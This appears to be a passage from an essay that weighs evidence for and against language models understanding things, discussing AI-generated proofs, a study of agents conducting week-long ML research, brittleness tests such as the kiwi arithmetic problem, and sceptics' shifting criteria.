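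A computer can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new, because the solution might already exist in an obscure paper that the model had read. Feng and colleagues therefore searched the agent's written reasoning for signs of what they called "subconscious plagiarism". If even one of the five solutions is new, a system that writes by predicting tokens has solved a problem that nobody had solved before, which refutes the claim that no such system can.

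Five out of 700 is less than 1%, so the result does little to show that the agent is reliable. It isn't clear what rate we should expect, though. Strong mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some of these problems, while others may have stayed open because hardly anyone tried them. A student who solved one of either kind would normally get credit for understanding that problem, even if they failed on the other 699.

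Gilestro also objects to sceptics who dismiss all such results because the training data might have contained the answers. Testers routinely check for overlap, and they may or may not find it. Anyone who assumes overlap without checking applies a standard that human mathematicians would also fail, because they learned by studying problems similar to the ones they later solved.

### A week of research

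A researcher also has to decide which experiments would answer a question and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do this by giving them the central questions of two papers. The papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving a different kind of data. The papers' authors graded the results.

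Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit to use the model, and further credit to run experiments on rented processors. It could use the web, delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to AI reviewing tools.

The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers fixed. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

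The research went badly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, found the writing almost impenetrable and said that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

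Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither used even half of its credit for the model, though the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

The agents' responses to their own mistakes are more interesting than their scores. When a new result seemed to reverse one agent's main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error, which is self-correction by any ordinary standard. But neither agent could step back from a plan that wasn't working. In about fifteen rounds of review, a copy of the model, given only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. For example, it observed that the personality traits under study were "hand-picked".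 The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments.

A model may therefore state what is wrong with a paper and still fail to act on it, much as GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme that it didn't follow. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether the reviewing copy recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

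This is good evidence that these agents lacked a researcher's judgement, but weaker evidence that they lacked understanding. Most people who understand machine learning couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either. The sample was also tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't specific to one model. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5.

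The description "it predicts the next token" also does not explain why the agents repaired computing environments well but chose datasets badly, since they did both by writing one token after another.

### Small changes of wording

The evidence on the last behaviour in the table, transferring a principle, gives sceptics more support. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model has to decide which of two statements fits an argument. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The model BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict which statement was correct. When they changed the dataset to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

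BERT's developers trained it to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, so it wasn't a next-token predictor. Its shortcut came from a flaw in the dataset, and any system trained on the same examples might have learned it.

Larger models have shown similar weaknesses. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems and tested models on them. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

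Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, which defends machine understanding, mentions another well-known failure. A model correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. A person who had learned the first fact would usually know the second, although people also recall some things, such as the alphabet, more easily in one direction.

The kiwi problem is the most informative of these cases, because the arithmetic is easy and the way the model receives its input doesn't explain the mistake. A model that subtracts the small kiwis is probably following a habit of using every number in a school problem. Schoolchildren do this too, and teachers reasonably take it as a sign that the children haven't understood the question.

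But developers have replaced all the models in these tests, and later models may have been trained on the published trick questions and might answer them from memory. To find out whether a current model is still brittle in this way, researchers have to write new variations and compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals. If token predictors can respond only to surface wording, as the sceptic's explanation may hold, models should keep scoring lower on new variations than on the originals, however much training improves. A steady narrowing of the gap would count against that explanation.

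### Credit for the model or for the system

The agents in these studies are very different from base models. Their developers post-trained them and gave them tools, notes and copies of themselves. The agents' achievements therefore don't show what next-token training can do on its own.

How much an agent's post-training and tools matter depends on which claim the sceptic is making. Bender and Koller's claim is about what a system can learn from text alone, so the fair test is a base model without tools, such as GPT-3 doing arithmetic. Someone who dismisses today's chatbots because they "just predict the next token" is objecting to the form of their output, which post-training and tools don't change. That objection is meant to apply to models with further training, so the sceptic can't use that training as a reason to discount an agent's successes.

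Gilestro points out that people use "LLM" for base models, chatbots, agents with tools, teams of people and models, and finished products. He makes his strongest claims about intelligence for agents and the larger systems, and claims very little for base models, which he says have no goals of their own.

A tool can also do the part of a task that would otherwise require ability. If an agent sends 3 + 5 to a calculator, the answer is no evidence that the model can add, although the model had to recognise that the question called for addition. Proof checkers are different because they only reject bad proofs. Something still has to produce a good one, and random guessing would almost never do that.

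Researchers can measure a tool's contribution by taking it away and running the task again. They can do the same for post-training by comparing a chatbot with the base model it came from, though a base model may do badly simply because it doesn't tend to follow instructions. A failure can also come from the scaffold, which is why Kirgis and colleagues tried a second one.

### Granting the behaviour and denying the understanding

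A sceptic can accept all the successes and still say that the systems don't understand anything. The objection is then that the behaviour isn't enough for understanding, which is different from the original claim that the mechanism couldn't produce the behaviour.

A system can behave as if it understands when it doesn't. Block's imaginary machine converses perfectly but, in most people's judgement, understands nothing, and BERT's high score turned out to depend on words like "not". *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) defends a reasonable version of the view that behaviour isn't enough. It accepts that a model with enough data and parameters could in theory become indistinguishable from a person at the other end of a wire. But it argues that understanding depends on the right internal representations, and that researchers who chase better test scores are "climbing the wrong hill".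 This view can be tested against evidence about those representations, such as the circuits that researchers have traced in Claude and other models.

Mitchell and Krakauer also think that human understanding depends on concepts and causal models, which they contrast with statistics about words. They leave open whether a large enough system of correlations could do everything that understanding does, and whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "spurious". In a 2022 survey that they cite, conducted before ChatGPT was released, 51% of 480 language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

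Sceptics often switch their criteria from performance to mechanism after a machine has passed a test, which looks suspicious. *Imitating Imitation* discusses a 2020 article in which Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, semantics and ethics and reported that it had failed. They called any interpretation of it as the beginning of general AI "uninformed science fiction". According to Gilestro, Floridi was still citing failures at simple mathematics and at the Turing test in 2023. Later models overcame several of these failures, and Gilestro says that Floridi then switched to criteria based on mechanism without changing his verdict.

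Sceptics can have good reasons for rejecting a test that a machine has passed. In one study that Gilestro cites, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, and GPT-4.5 did better in a later study. But Block had already rejected the Turing test in 1981, so he would have had nothing to retract. The researchers who stopped trusting BERT's score also had a good reason, because they had found a way to pass the test without following the argument. A sceptic who rejects a test after a machine passes it should likewise be able to describe how a system without the ability could have passed, and then look for signs that this one passed that way.

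Gilestro is sometimes too quick to see bad faith. He criticises a 2025 paper by Loru and colleagues for describing language models' performance at judging the credibility of news sources as an illusion of knowledge. The six models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while people did no better than chance. This does sound like a double standard, but the models might have done well by recalling what their training text says about each outlet's reputation. If so, they weren't assessing credibility in the way the experts did. Whether that happened is a factual question, and it matters to anyone who wants to use a model on an unknown website.

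Floridi argues that language models lack intelligence, however well they perform, because intelligence requires processing meanings and the models work only on the formal structure of text. Gilestro calls this tautological because, once we accept the premises, nothing a model did could count against the conclusion. But the conclusion of any valid argument follows from its premises, so this can't be the whole objection. The weak point is the claim that models work only on formal structure. If its only support is that models are statistical systems trained on text, it repeats the redescription fallacy by presenting the missing premise as a description. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge of tautology if Floridi's defenders specified a finding that would show a model dealing with meaning.

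Some denials that AI systems understand are immune to evidence. Nonzero points out that if understanding includes the subjective experience of understanding, we may never know whether an AI has it, and anyone who defines the word that way makes the argument "impervious to counterargument". Gilestro similarly uses Bayes' rule to argue that if a supposed ingredient of understanding makes no difference to what a system does or to anything researchers could find inside it, no observation can change the odds that the system has it.

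He concludes that we should drop such ingredients from our account of intelligence, as scientists dropped the ether. That seems right for intelligence, but experience is harder to drop, because each of us knows from our own case that it exists. By the same calculation, someone who confidently says that a chatbot has experiences would have no more evidence than someone who denies it.

A sceptic can legitimately define understanding in terms of experience, or argue for a conceptual claim, as Searle did, from premises that no experiment could test. But a sceptic who does either cannot use an agent's lack of understanding to predict its failures. If an agent could lack understanding and still do everything that an agent with understanding does, its lack of understanding is no reason to expect it to miscount the kiwis or botch the next research project.
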